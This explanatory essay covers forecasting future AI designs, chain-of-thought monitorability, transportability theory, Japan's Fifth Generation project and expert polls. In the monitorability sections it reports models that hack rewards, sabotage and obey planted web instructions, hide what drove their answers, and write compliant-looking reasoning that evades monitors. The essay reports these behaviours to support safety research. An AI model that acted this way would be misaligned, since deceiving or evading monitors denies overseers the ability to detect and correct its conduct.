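# Forecasting which AI architectures and training paradigms will actually be built

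## Why predicting an AI system's behaviour requires predicting its design

Forecasting AI designs means predicting what structure future AI systems will have and how they will learn. Companies and investors make such forecasts for commercial reasons. AI safety researchers also have a use for them, because they can experiment only on existing systems, while the systems that worry them most are more capable ones that nobody has built yet. An experimental result from 2026 applies to a system built in 2030 only if the later system keeps whatever feature produced the result, and that depends on engineering decisions that companies have not yet made.

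A design here means an architecture and a training paradigm. The architecture is the model's fixed structure, which determines how information flows through it, and doesn't include the numerical values the model learns. The training paradigm is the general method by which the model learns those values.

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position draws on earlier positions through attention, which weighs how much each earlier position matters for the current one. The output of the top layer is used to predict the next token. The system adds that token to the text and runs the whole stack again.

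Developers usually train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely. In recent years developers have used RL to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares these steps to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

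### A finding that depends on the design

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, collected cases from several laboratories in which models exploited flaws in their reward, manipulated data or obeyed instructions planted on a website. The models often wrote that they were doing so in their chain of thought, using phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". An automated monitor that reads the chain of thought can therefore catch some misbehaviour that a monitor of actions alone would miss.

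Models reason in text partly because they have to. In a single pass through the model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from a late layer can get back to the first layers only as a written token. A calculation with enough sequential steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. People can read that text because a model pretrained on human writing tends to use words in roughly their ordinary senses. RL usually rewards the final answer and not the reasoning, so it does not directly penalise a chain of thought that contains an intention the answer would hide. On easier tasks, which the model could do without writing out its reasoning, Korbak and colleagues find only a tendency to write it out, which they regard as a much less reliable basis for monitoring.

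Each step of this account depends on how developers build models today, and developers could change any of those practices. An architecture that returned internal results to the lower layers without turning them into words (latent reasoning) would remove the need to reason in words. With much more RL, the wording might drift away from readable English. If developers graded the chain of thought itself, say for brevity or inoffensive content, a model might learn to leave out the revealing parts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also warns that changes in rewards or architecture could eliminate readable reasoning.

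### Transport

The general problem is an old one in medicine and the social sciences: when does a result from one population apply to another? Transport means carrying a finding from the systems in which researchers made it to other systems, with a stated justification. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, gave the idea a formal treatment. They complained that the existing literature consisted mostly of "threats", lists of what might go wrong when one generalises, and seldom of assumptions that would make generalising legitimate. Researchers, in their words, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". (Much writing about future AI has the same habit.)

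Their first example is a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles randomly assign a treatment and estimate its effect in every age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and where nobody will repeat the trial. If people of a given age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

A star marks the target population, New York. Terms without a star come from Los Angeles.

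- P∗(y | do(x)) is the unknown: the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there received treatment x. The expression do(x) stands for an intervention, as opposed to observing people who happened to choose the treatment.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome under treatment among people of age z. The Los Angeles trial measured it.
- P∗(z) is the proportion of New Yorkers who are of age z, a figure available without any experiment.
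- Σ_z is an instruction to add up the products over all age groups.

Suppose the treatment works with probability 0.8 in younger people and 0.4 in older people in both cities. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are young, it works in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 of cases there. If 40 per cent of people in New York are young, it works in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 of cases.

This reasoning depends on the assumption about people of the same age, and Pearl and Bareinboim devised the selection diagram to make such assumptions explicit. An ordinary causal diagram has an arrow from one variable to another where the first helps to determine the second. A selection diagram adds nodes labelled S, each with an arrow into a variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Here "mechanism" covers both the rule that sets the variable's value and the distribution of the background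 factors that enter the rule. In the trial example, an S arrow points to age because New York's population is older. No S arrow points to the outcome, and its absence represents the assumption that justifies the formula. The formula is valid if, when x is set experimentally, the outcome is independent of S given z, a set of variables fixed before treatment. An analyst who has no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism draws an S arrow into every variable, and then the Los Angeles trial provides no information about New York.

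Choosing z also requires causal knowledge. Suppose the researchers had recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency is correlated with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. Suppose also that the two cities differ in proficiency. If New Yorkers learn the skill earlier in life and the cities' ages match, the Los Angeles result holds in New York without adjustment. If the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data fit both explanations equally well, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

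A similar dispute over AI began in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked the change to a new technique used to build the model. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and now a researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to greater intelligence, not architecture. If architecture caused the change, forecasters have to sort future systems by architecture before applying the older finding to them. If greater intelligence caused it, a future system with a familiar architecture could still lose the property as it becomes more capable.

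### A population that nobody can sample

To apply the formula to AI, let x be giving a model a hard task that it can pass by cheating, let y be the event that its chain of thought reveals the cheating, and let z be the model's design. Laboratories can measure P(y | do(x), z) for the designs they have. A census supplies P∗(z) when z is the age of New Yorkers, but no equivalent data exist for the designs of AI systems in 2030. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition of transportability requires such data, because the answer must be computable from experiments on the source population and observations of the target.

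A forecast has to take their place. The design distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the different designs a future AI system might have. The formula still works with this distribution as P∗(z), but the result means something different. The age structure of New York is a frequency, which a larger sample estimates better, while a design distribution is a degree of belief about what companies will do, which further tests on present models do little to improve. A researcher who claims without qualification that a present finding will hold for future systems is in effect making a technological forecast, usually one that puts nearly all the probability on today's design.

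Even a perfect forecast of the weights, meaning how common each design will be, would not always be enough. Reweighting adjusts for the new proportions of designs but keeps the rate measured for each design in the source. If the mechanism that produces y has changed, which the selection diagram shows as an S arrow pointing directly at y, those rates are wrong for the target and reweighting cannot correct them.

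*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a small example of a prediction rule that works well in the settings where it was tested and fails in a new one. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label in two source settings and one target setting. One rule used the direct causes of the label plus an extra feature, which in both sources supplied nearly all the information that those causes left out. This rule was wrong 1 per cent of the time in one source and 4 per cent in the other. In the target, the mechanism behind the extra feature was different, and the error rate rose to 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. A second rule, which used only the direct causes, was wrong 20 per cent of the time in all three settings, so the first rule looked much better on the source data alone. Similarly, a safety finding that has held in every model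 so far could fail in a model with a different design, and we can't tell whether it will until someone explains why it held.

Experimenters have begun to test whether the mechanism behind the chain-of-thought finding changes with a model's design. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) examines transformers that send text through the same layers several times before producing each token, which allows more computation between one written word and the next. In the Ouro models, from the Chinese company ByteDance, experimenters can change the number of passes while keeping the learned values fixed, so little else varies. Wang and colleagues put the correct answer into the question as the user's guess, told the model to conceal what had driven its answer, and had a second model judge whether the chain of thought disclosed that the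 model had relied on the guess. When they doubled the passes from four to eight, the smaller Ouro model's monitorability score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic problems, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering.

The other five groups of tasks showed no such decline, and looped models overall were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The result still supports drawing an arrow from this feature of the architecture to y, at least on some tasks and under instructions to conceal. The evidence comes from one family of small models, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

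A change in training can have the same effect even when the architecture stays the same. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared control models with models whose training reward did not match the intended task. The control models cheated in about 5 per cent of runs on average.

The models with the mismatched reward cheated in at least 59 per cent of coding runs and at least 93 per cent of runs on two other kinds of task. A monitor that read their reasoning mostly failed to detect the cheating. The best monitorability score for any model and task was 0.34, where the maximum is 1. Some of the models wrote reasoning that looked fully compliant, and others wrote hardly any. The variable z therefore has to describe the reward as well as the network.

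### Designs without data: a worked range

Some designs have no measured rate at all. Statisticians call this problem a failure of positivity, which occurs when the target population has characteristics that never appear in the source. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common responses. An analyst can restrict the target to the part that the data cover, but for AI that would mean claiming only that the finding holds for future systems much like the present ones, which leaves the original question unanswered. Or the analyst can leave the troublesome characteristic out of the adjustment, on the assumption that it makes little difference. The paper proposes combining the data with a simulation model instead. Small experimental systems such as Ouro play a similar role for AI by giving a rough measurement of a design before anyone builds it at full scale.

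An analyst can sometimes combine partial evidence from several sources. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) works through a case in which one source supplies observations, another supplies experiments, and the product of the two gives the answer for a target that neither source reproduces. If nobody has thought of a design, however, the analyst has nothing to simulate or combine, but can still report a range.

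The following example is invented. A forecaster considers three possibilities for a future system and asks whether its chain of thought will reveal cheating.

| Design of the future system | Probability of the design | Probability that the finding holds, given the design | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current design | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Known variant | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Unknown design | 0.2 | no evidence: anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.20 |

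The two known designs contribute 0.64. The total stays at 0.64 if the finding never holds under the unknown design and rises to 0.84 if it always holds. The answer is therefore a range, and its width, 0.20, is the probability that the forecaster gave to the unknown design. Better experiments on the two known designs can shift the range but not narrow it.

Economists use this calculation for surveys with missing answers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the version that Charles Manski proposed in 1989, in which an analyst who assumes nothing about the missing outcomes gets a bound as wide as the probability that an outcome is missing. Assumptions can narrow the bound. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one kind, which limits how far the unobserved average may lie from the observed one. In the invented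 example, the known designs average 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. If the forecaster assumes that the unknown design's rate is 0.1 to 0.4 lower, that rate lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and the overall range shrinks to 0.72 to 0.78. The narrower range is only as credible as the assumption, and it is hard to see what could support an assumption about a design that nobody can describe.

Results of this form have a name in the theory of transport: *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a quantity partially transportable if the source data and the selection diagram confine it to an interval strictly inside 0 to 1. Jalaldoust and colleagues compute the worst case over every causal model that fits both, and their guarantees hold if the diagram is right. The range in the example also depends on the forecaster's weights, which may be badly wrong. Moving 0.1 of probability from the current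 design to the unknown one changes the range to 0.55 to 0.85, which lowers the bottom by 0.09 and hardly changes the top. A forecaster who underrates the chance of a surprise will therefore mostly set the bottom of the range too high, and that worst case is the figure a cautious planner would want to use.

The 0.9 in the first row is also somewhat doubtful, because it has to be the rate for a future system of the current design, and the available measurements come from present systems. If Korbak is right that capability drove the decline in Astra, the measured rate is too high for a more capable successor, even one with the same architecture and the same kind of reward.

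### Level of detail

The rows of such a table could be broad or narrow, because a forecast can describe a design at any level of detail, from "a neural network" down to a particular kind of layer or reward. "Future AI systems will be neural networks" and "future AI systems will come from outcome-rewarded RL on a pretrained transformer" could both come true through the same event, but the second excludes far more possibilities, so it can never be more probable than the first. A forecaster who was right about neural networks hasn't shown that they foresaw RL on transformers, and one who named the wrong recipe may still have been right about the broad class. A forecaster's score therefore means little unless they stated the level of detail in advance.

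Broad categories also cause errors in the transport formula. The rate at which a finding holds among "neural networks" is an average over the kinds of neural network sampled, and a sample from 2026 consists largely of transformers. If the mixture changes, the average can change even when each kind behaves as before. Language proficiency failed in the New York example for the same reason, because people with equal proficiency could differ in age, and the effect depended on age rather than proficiency.

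How much detail a forecast needs depends on the finding in question. For the finding that a model's reasoning is readable, it matters whether internal results can return to the lower layers without passing through words, and whether the reward bears on the chain of thought. The exact number of attention layers probably does not matter much. Broader findings need less detailed forecasts. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested small models whose intermediate steps are internal states instead of text. A monitor of written reasoning has nothing to read there, so the claim that one can read a model's intentions in its reasoning fails for these models. But a simple classifier that took the models' internal activations as input could still detect when an answer depended on a planted hint, and it was the most consistently good monitor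 across tasks and kinds of reasoning. The broader claim that some monitor with access to the internals can detect such reliance therefore still held under the changed design, although the experiment covered only models of about a billion parameters.

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on a forecast of how AI systems will be designed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will remain the dominant route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future, and it argues the case in detail for the years up to 2030. It defines the paradigm by the growth of computation and data, the central role of learning and search, and algorithmic improvements that make both more efficient. According to the paper, much of the research would lose its relevance if progress stalled, but the danger would also be less of a concern. If a different paradigm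 took over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach.

At this level of detail the forecast is fairly safe, but it leaves open whether a model's reasoning will be readable, because the definition covers both looped transformers and models whose reward penalises long chains of thought. The same document makes a narrower forecast when it sets aside the risk that a model's goals might shift while it reasons during use. It does so partly because reasoning strong enough to cause the shift may require "significant architectural innovation", since current architectures give up sequential reasoning power in exchange for efficient parallel training. The broad forecast could hold until 2030 even if the narrower one fails within a year or two.

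## What experts expected before deep learning: the Fifth Generation project and the polls of 2009 to 2013

Google DeepMind's forecast is broad enough to remain correct through many changes of design. The Japanese government backed a much narrower forecast in 1982, when it launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for AI. The planners assumed that AI would work by formal logic, but since the 2010s the field has relied on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The planners' forecast was wrong even though their machines ran about as fast as the designers had promised.

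### A national project built on logic

By the end of the 1970s, Japan's computer makers had roughly caught up with their foreign competitors, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a project that would produce original technology. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the planning written by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project. A committee and its subcommittee met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. They discussed options including supercomputers, workstations and large databases, and settled on a machine whose basic operation would be inference from stored knowledge, with many processors working at once.

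The planners started from Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and then poses a question. The system looks for a chain of rules that answers it. Given that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one match between a question and a fact or rule.

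The planners wanted computers that could process knowledge and work in parallel, and logic programming seemed to suit both aims. Knowledge could be written as facts and rules. Because a logic program describes a problem without fixing every step of the solution, different processors could in principle try different rules at the same time. *Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, calls logical inference over knowledge bases the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls logic programming the project's central working hypothesis.

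MITI spent about 54 billion yen over what became eleven years: 8 billion in the first three, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion in a final year of evaluation and improvement. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the total as $416.54 million and the staff as around 100 young engineers. The target was a prototype with about a thousand processors, running at between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* puts the best Prolog performance at the time of the announcement at 40,000 LIPS, so even the lower target required a 2,500-fold increase.

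The forecast behind this plan combined claims at several levels of detail: that knowledge processing would become a main use of computers, that inference was the right basis for it, that a logic language should connect the software to the hardware, and that the hardware should be of a new kind.

The researchers soon had to change languages. Prolog tries alternatives one after another and goes back when one fails, and Furukawa describes its lack of concurrency as a serious problem. Ueda, who worked on the project, designed a replacement called GHC, which became the core of the project's language, KL1. In languages of this family, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), each rule carries a condition called a guard, and the system runs only the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently drops the others. This suits parallel machines but gives up Prolog's built-in search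 for solutions.

Warren, who led a logic programming group at the University of Bristol, thought KL1 gave up too much. Programmers had to spell out parallel algorithms themselves, although one attraction of logic programming had been that the machine might find the parallelism on its own. Warren wrote that it was arguable whether this was still logic programming in the original sense.

### Fast machines without users

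The project met its speed target. ICOT built one parallel inference machine with 512 processors and another with 256, fewer than the thousand planned. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, give a speed of 150 million LIPS, within the planned range. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, pointed out that these were not quite the same LIPS as in the original target, and Warren considered an inference in KL1 slightly less powerful than one in Prolog. Even so, Warren thought the result remarkable because large parallel machines hardly existed when the project began.

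The machines were useful for research. ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, described an open mathematical problem that MGTP solved in three hours on a 256-processor machine. A single processor of the same power would have needed a month.

The Fifth Generation project never attracted commercial users. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that its applications remained demonstrations. The computer manufacturers that supplied its staff became disenchanted, partly because customers saw little they could use and partly because the project relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire found very little of the technology in actual use by the end. Gallaire had expected to see some, despite never believing that large parts of the plan could succeed.

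Supporters had hoped that ten years of work would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt. Shapiro (1992), whose own language had influenced GHC, wrote that the applications showed the practicality of the approach "but not its conclusive superiority". Shapiro attributed this partly to a lack of time but more to the artificial setting, because the people who needed the applications should have written them. Meeting the LIPS target couldn't prove superiority either, since a machine can perform 150 million logical inferences a second whether or not logical inference is a good way to build AI.

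### How ordinary computers caught up

Stickel gave an economic explanation for why interest in special processors had faded for Prolog and for Lisp, another AI language. A chip designed for one programming language can outperform a general-purpose chip, but it sells in far smaller numbers, so its maker has to charge more to recover the development cost and has less money for the next design. Sales of a mass-market chip pay for steady improvement until it competes with the specialised chip, even on tasks it doesn't suit.

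The time needed to develop specialised hardware also put ICOT at a disadvantage. Bibel (1992) observed in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that general-purpose machines kept improving while engineers were still developing a specialised one, and that this could cancel the benefit of specialisation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a special machine starts out five times as fast as a general-purpose one on logic programs, and its maker can't afford a new design. Furukawa estimated that the number of gates on a chip quadrupled every three years. If general-purpose speed grew at the same rate, the gap would close after 3 × log 5 / log 4 ≈ 3.5 years, about a third of the project's length. ICOT kept redesigning its machines and reduced the processor from more than ten circuit boards to one, but it had to fund each new design from a research budget.

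Warren reported that by 1992 advanced RISC processors (general-purpose chips with a simplified set of instructions) matched or beat ICOT's sequential workstations on logic programs. He also thought that commercial parallel computers could come close to ICOT's parallel machines if someone moved the software across. Few outsiders could try that software, because large programs ran only on ICOT's own hardware. In 1993 a two-year follow-on project began to move the language and operating system to ordinary Unix computers. Van Roy (1995) wrote that the design of Prolog hardware had died down since 1990 because compilers and standard hardware had both improved so fast.

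This defeat concerned only the narrowest part of the forecast. Logic is not a worse basis for AI just because logic programs run equally well on cheap computers. If anything, cheap computers made the approach easier to try, and it still did not take over. The claim that logic was the right basis for AI failed separately, because logic programming lacked applications that did better than the alternatives.

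### Judging the project

In June 1992 ICOT's foreign colleagues met to evaluate the project, and most judged it favourably. Warren called it "a considerable success" and blamed the original announcement for raising expectations that no project could have met. Tick (1992) wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Bibel conceded that the project was "a total failure" if judged by its economic effects, but rejected that standard for basic research. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with speeding up work in other countries and training a generation of Japanese researchers.

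Many of these evaluators had an interest in the verdict. Speaker after speaker urged the two MITI officials at the workshop to keep the institute open. Shapiro, who took part, compared the workshop to "psychological warfare" against the officials by a "Logic Programming Mafia", but knew of no coordination among the speakers and said they might well be right. Their agreement is decent evidence that the research was good, but much weaker evidence that logic was the right approach, since they had built their own careers on it.

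Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, gave the best defence of the forecast, arguing that the planners had no alternative to logic in 1982 because neural networks were "a good seven years away". Treleaven also read the plans for MITI's next programme and found them almost identical to the 1982 plan, with "Neural Networks" in place of "Logic". Kahaner (1992) described a more mixed programme that combined massively parallel, optical and neural computing with logic programming. Still, the resemblance suggests that the planners' general ambitions had little to do with logic, and that they chose it because it was what the field had to offer at the time.

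The defence is only partial, because a planner who can see just one candidate has good reason to suspect that a better one will turn up, and can leave room for it. Warren complained that ICOT had instead fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables years in advance, so researchers could not reconsider their direction as a project of this kind requires.

### The polls of 2009 and 2011

Later forecasters asked experts directly. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a March 2009 survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, respondents could choose either an integrative design combining several methods or one of seven techniques: evolutionary learning,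 neural networks, a large store of knowledge entered by hand, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, nonlinear dynamical systems or mathematical theory.

A strong majority favoured integration, which probably meant joining several distinct methods in one system. Probability theory had the most support among the specific techniques, though none had strong support from more than a few people. It is hard to say whether the majority was right, because "integration" could describe almost any complicated machine, including a current language model trained in stages and connected to a search engine.

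Their opinions about money are easier to check. The questionnaire asked what would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year (or $1 billion on some copies, because of a typing error). *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts doubted massive funding would help much, especially if it went to relatively few approaches. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Several mentioned the Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that had failed by following a single paradigm. Companies have since spent enormous sums on large neural networks, with far better results than these experts expected. The experts seem to have concluded from the Japanese project that concentrated funding fails in general, though it may have failed there only because the money went to logic-based AI.

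For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a January 2011 conference held by their own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They received 35 responses, a rate of about 41 per cent. Thirty-two people answered a question about how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. Eight expected whole brain emulation, in which a brain is scanned in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Twelve expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one, related to the brain as planes are to birds.

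An exactly even split would put 10.7 people behind each answer. The usual test for such counts adds up the squared differences from that number and divides by it:

χ² = [(8 − 10.7)² + (12 − 10.7)² + (12 − 10.7)²] / 10.7 ≈ 1.0

If opinion were evenly divided, a sample of 32 would be at least this uneven about 61 per cent of the time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore reported that they could not distinguish the result from an even distribution, and advised treating the whole poll with great caution. The wording also makes the forecast hard to score. A language model is a neural network, so it could be called biologically inspired, but it learns from text in a way no animal does.

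Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Of the 24 answers they list, ten mention an emulated brain or the intelligence of an animal, such as a mouse, rat, dog or monkey. Those respondents apparently expected machines to match the intelligence of progressively smarter animals before reaching that of humans. Another respondent suggested winning an Oxford Union-style debate. Developers have since built systems that argue in fluent English without first reproducing the intelligence of a rat.

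### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran the largest of the three polls, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and 170 of the 549 people they invited responded. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited living authors in AI. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

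| Approach | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms drawn from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| A method currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolution-based algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
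| Another method known to at least one investigator | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

The percentages in the table add up to 473, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes, and a tick meant only that an approach might be among the largest contributors. The figures, about 40 per cent for neural networks and half that for logic, are therefore not estimates of how likely each design was. Dividing them all by 4.73 would make the column add up to 100, but the results still wouldn't be probabilities, because several approaches can contribute to one system, and faster hardware helps nearly all of them.

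The answers also depended heavily on wording. "Embodied systems" attracted 34.9 per cent and "robotics" only 4.1 per cent, although robots are the most obvious example of embodied systems. Bayesian nets, a technique for reasoning with probabilities, came last, whereas probability theory had ranked first among the specific techniques at AGI-09. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two answered "never" when Müller and Bostrom asked by what year such a machine would have a 10 per cent chance of existing.

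Müller and Bostrom didn't put much weight on this question. They included it partly to get respondents thinking about what such a machine would involve before giving dates, and they described the options as "an eclectic mix" whose particular contents were "not of much significance". They also wanted to know whether people who favoured different approaches expected different timetables, for example whether those who thought a body essential expected a longer wait. They found no relevant correlation, so most respondents evidently did not base their dates on a view about which design would succeed.

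### Ingredients without a recipe

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets were all on the list, and more than a third of respondents chose each one. Developers later combined the three to make language models. The published percentages don't show that a third of the experts foresaw this, because the share who chose all three could be anywhere from 0 to 35.5 per cent. If the choices were independent, the share would be 0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355, or about 5 per cent, which is roughly nine people.

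Even those nine could not have specified language modelling, the training of a network to predict text, which proved to be the decisive step. The closest option was "another method known to at least one investigator". Respondents could indicate that they expected data to matter, but not what data, or what the network would learn to do with it, and findings such as readable reasoning depend on those details.

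The 32.5 per cent for a completely unknown method can't be used for the "unknown design" row in the previous section's invented table, because it measures how many people chose that answer rather than how much probability each of them gave to a surprise. Whether those people were right depends on how specifically "method" is defined. The particular architecture was unknown, since the transformer did not exist in 2013, but neural networks as a general approach were fourth on the list.

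The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which was ticked by 46 per cent of the participants in the AGI conferences and none of the most-cited authors. Only 29 of the cited authors responded, so the survey could have missed a little support among them by chance, but not support anywhere near 46 per cent. If a tenth of such authors favoured emulation, a sample of 29 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The AGI participants made up 42 per cent of the sample but about two-thirds of those who ticked emulation, so the overall figure of 29.0 per cent mostly reflects whom Müller and Bostrom invited and who replied. The response rate was 65 per cent among the AGI participants, who had attended conferences that the two had helped to organise or host, and 10 per cent in the Greek association.

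Bostrom still treated emulation as a serious possibility in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for which the poll was partly intended. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists the book's five routes to an intellect far beyond the human level: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom argued that having several routes made it more likely that one of them would succeed. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also expected that work on emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the workings of the brain, before it produced even a crude copy of a mind. The five routes are a sensible division for asking whether superintelligence will arrive at all, but they are of little use for predicting a design, because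 "artificial intelligence" would have been correct whether logic machines or language models had succeeded.

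## How pretrained language models came to dominate, and who expected it

None of the polls of 2009 to 2013 offered language modelling as an option. A decade later, nearly every leading AI system began as a language model. Three separate developments led to this. Predicting text became the main training objective. The transformer replaced recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. A single trained model also proved able to do many tasks from instructions or examples in its input, without retraining for each one.

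A forecaster could have expected text prediction, which people had argued for since the 1990s, and still missed the transformer and the use of one model for many tasks. Hardly anyone could have named the transformer before June 2017, when a group at Google introduced it for machine translation. The idea of using one model for many tasks had little experimental support until 2019.

### Games, robots and rational agents

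Between 2015 and 2018 the best-known results in AI came from games. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that learned from human games and then by RL, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. OpenAI's RL agents beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Even researchers who were skeptical of RL worked on it. In his slides *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017), the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, mentioned that the laboratory had won a 2016 contest based on the shooting game Doom and had built software for training agents to play StarCraft. On the same slide he wrote that the most common kind of RL works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world".

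Safety researchers mostly had agents in mind too. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technological risks, circulated *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* as a guide for grant applicants. According to the survey, AI researchers had focused for about 20 years on building intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in an environment, and had judged them by statistical and economic standards of rationality. The survey's long-term topics included keeping an agent's goals stable and telling safe agent architectures from unsafe ones.

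Some of the survey's proposals for proving that a system would behave as intended depended on building agents from separate modules, such as a predictive model, a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and a policy for choosing actions. Engineers could then combine guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole. A transformer trained on text has no identifiable utility function, so engineers would have no such module to prove guarantees about.

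*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) started from machine learning as engineers practised it. It listed five research problems, including avoiding side effects and avoiding reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot, and much of the discussion assumed reinforcement learning. Office robots did not become the typical AI system, but reward hacking also occurred in language models once developers trained them with rewards, because it requires only a flawed reward and a capable learner.

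The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for mathematical work on idealised agents, hedged in 2016. Its talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced a new research programme on the premise that future AGI would plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning of the time.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, made the forecast explicit in November 2016, when he put the chance of building "prosaic AGI" at more than 10 per cent. He used the term for a system that replicates human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) borrowed this definition. He argued that the chance was high enough to justify making prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

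Christiano also estimated how much researchers lose by planning without knowing the details. If each possible design needs its own safety method and the most likely design has probability p, researchers who work only on that design have probability p of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would raise that probability to 1, so foresight can multiply the expected value of their work by at most 1/p. If p is 0.25, foresight could make the work at most four times as valuable.

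This is reassuring only if p is fairly large, and p falls as the description gets more detailed. At p = 0.01, the bound is a factor of 100. Christiano answered that the details most likely to matter were large-scale architectural decisions, of which there are relatively few.

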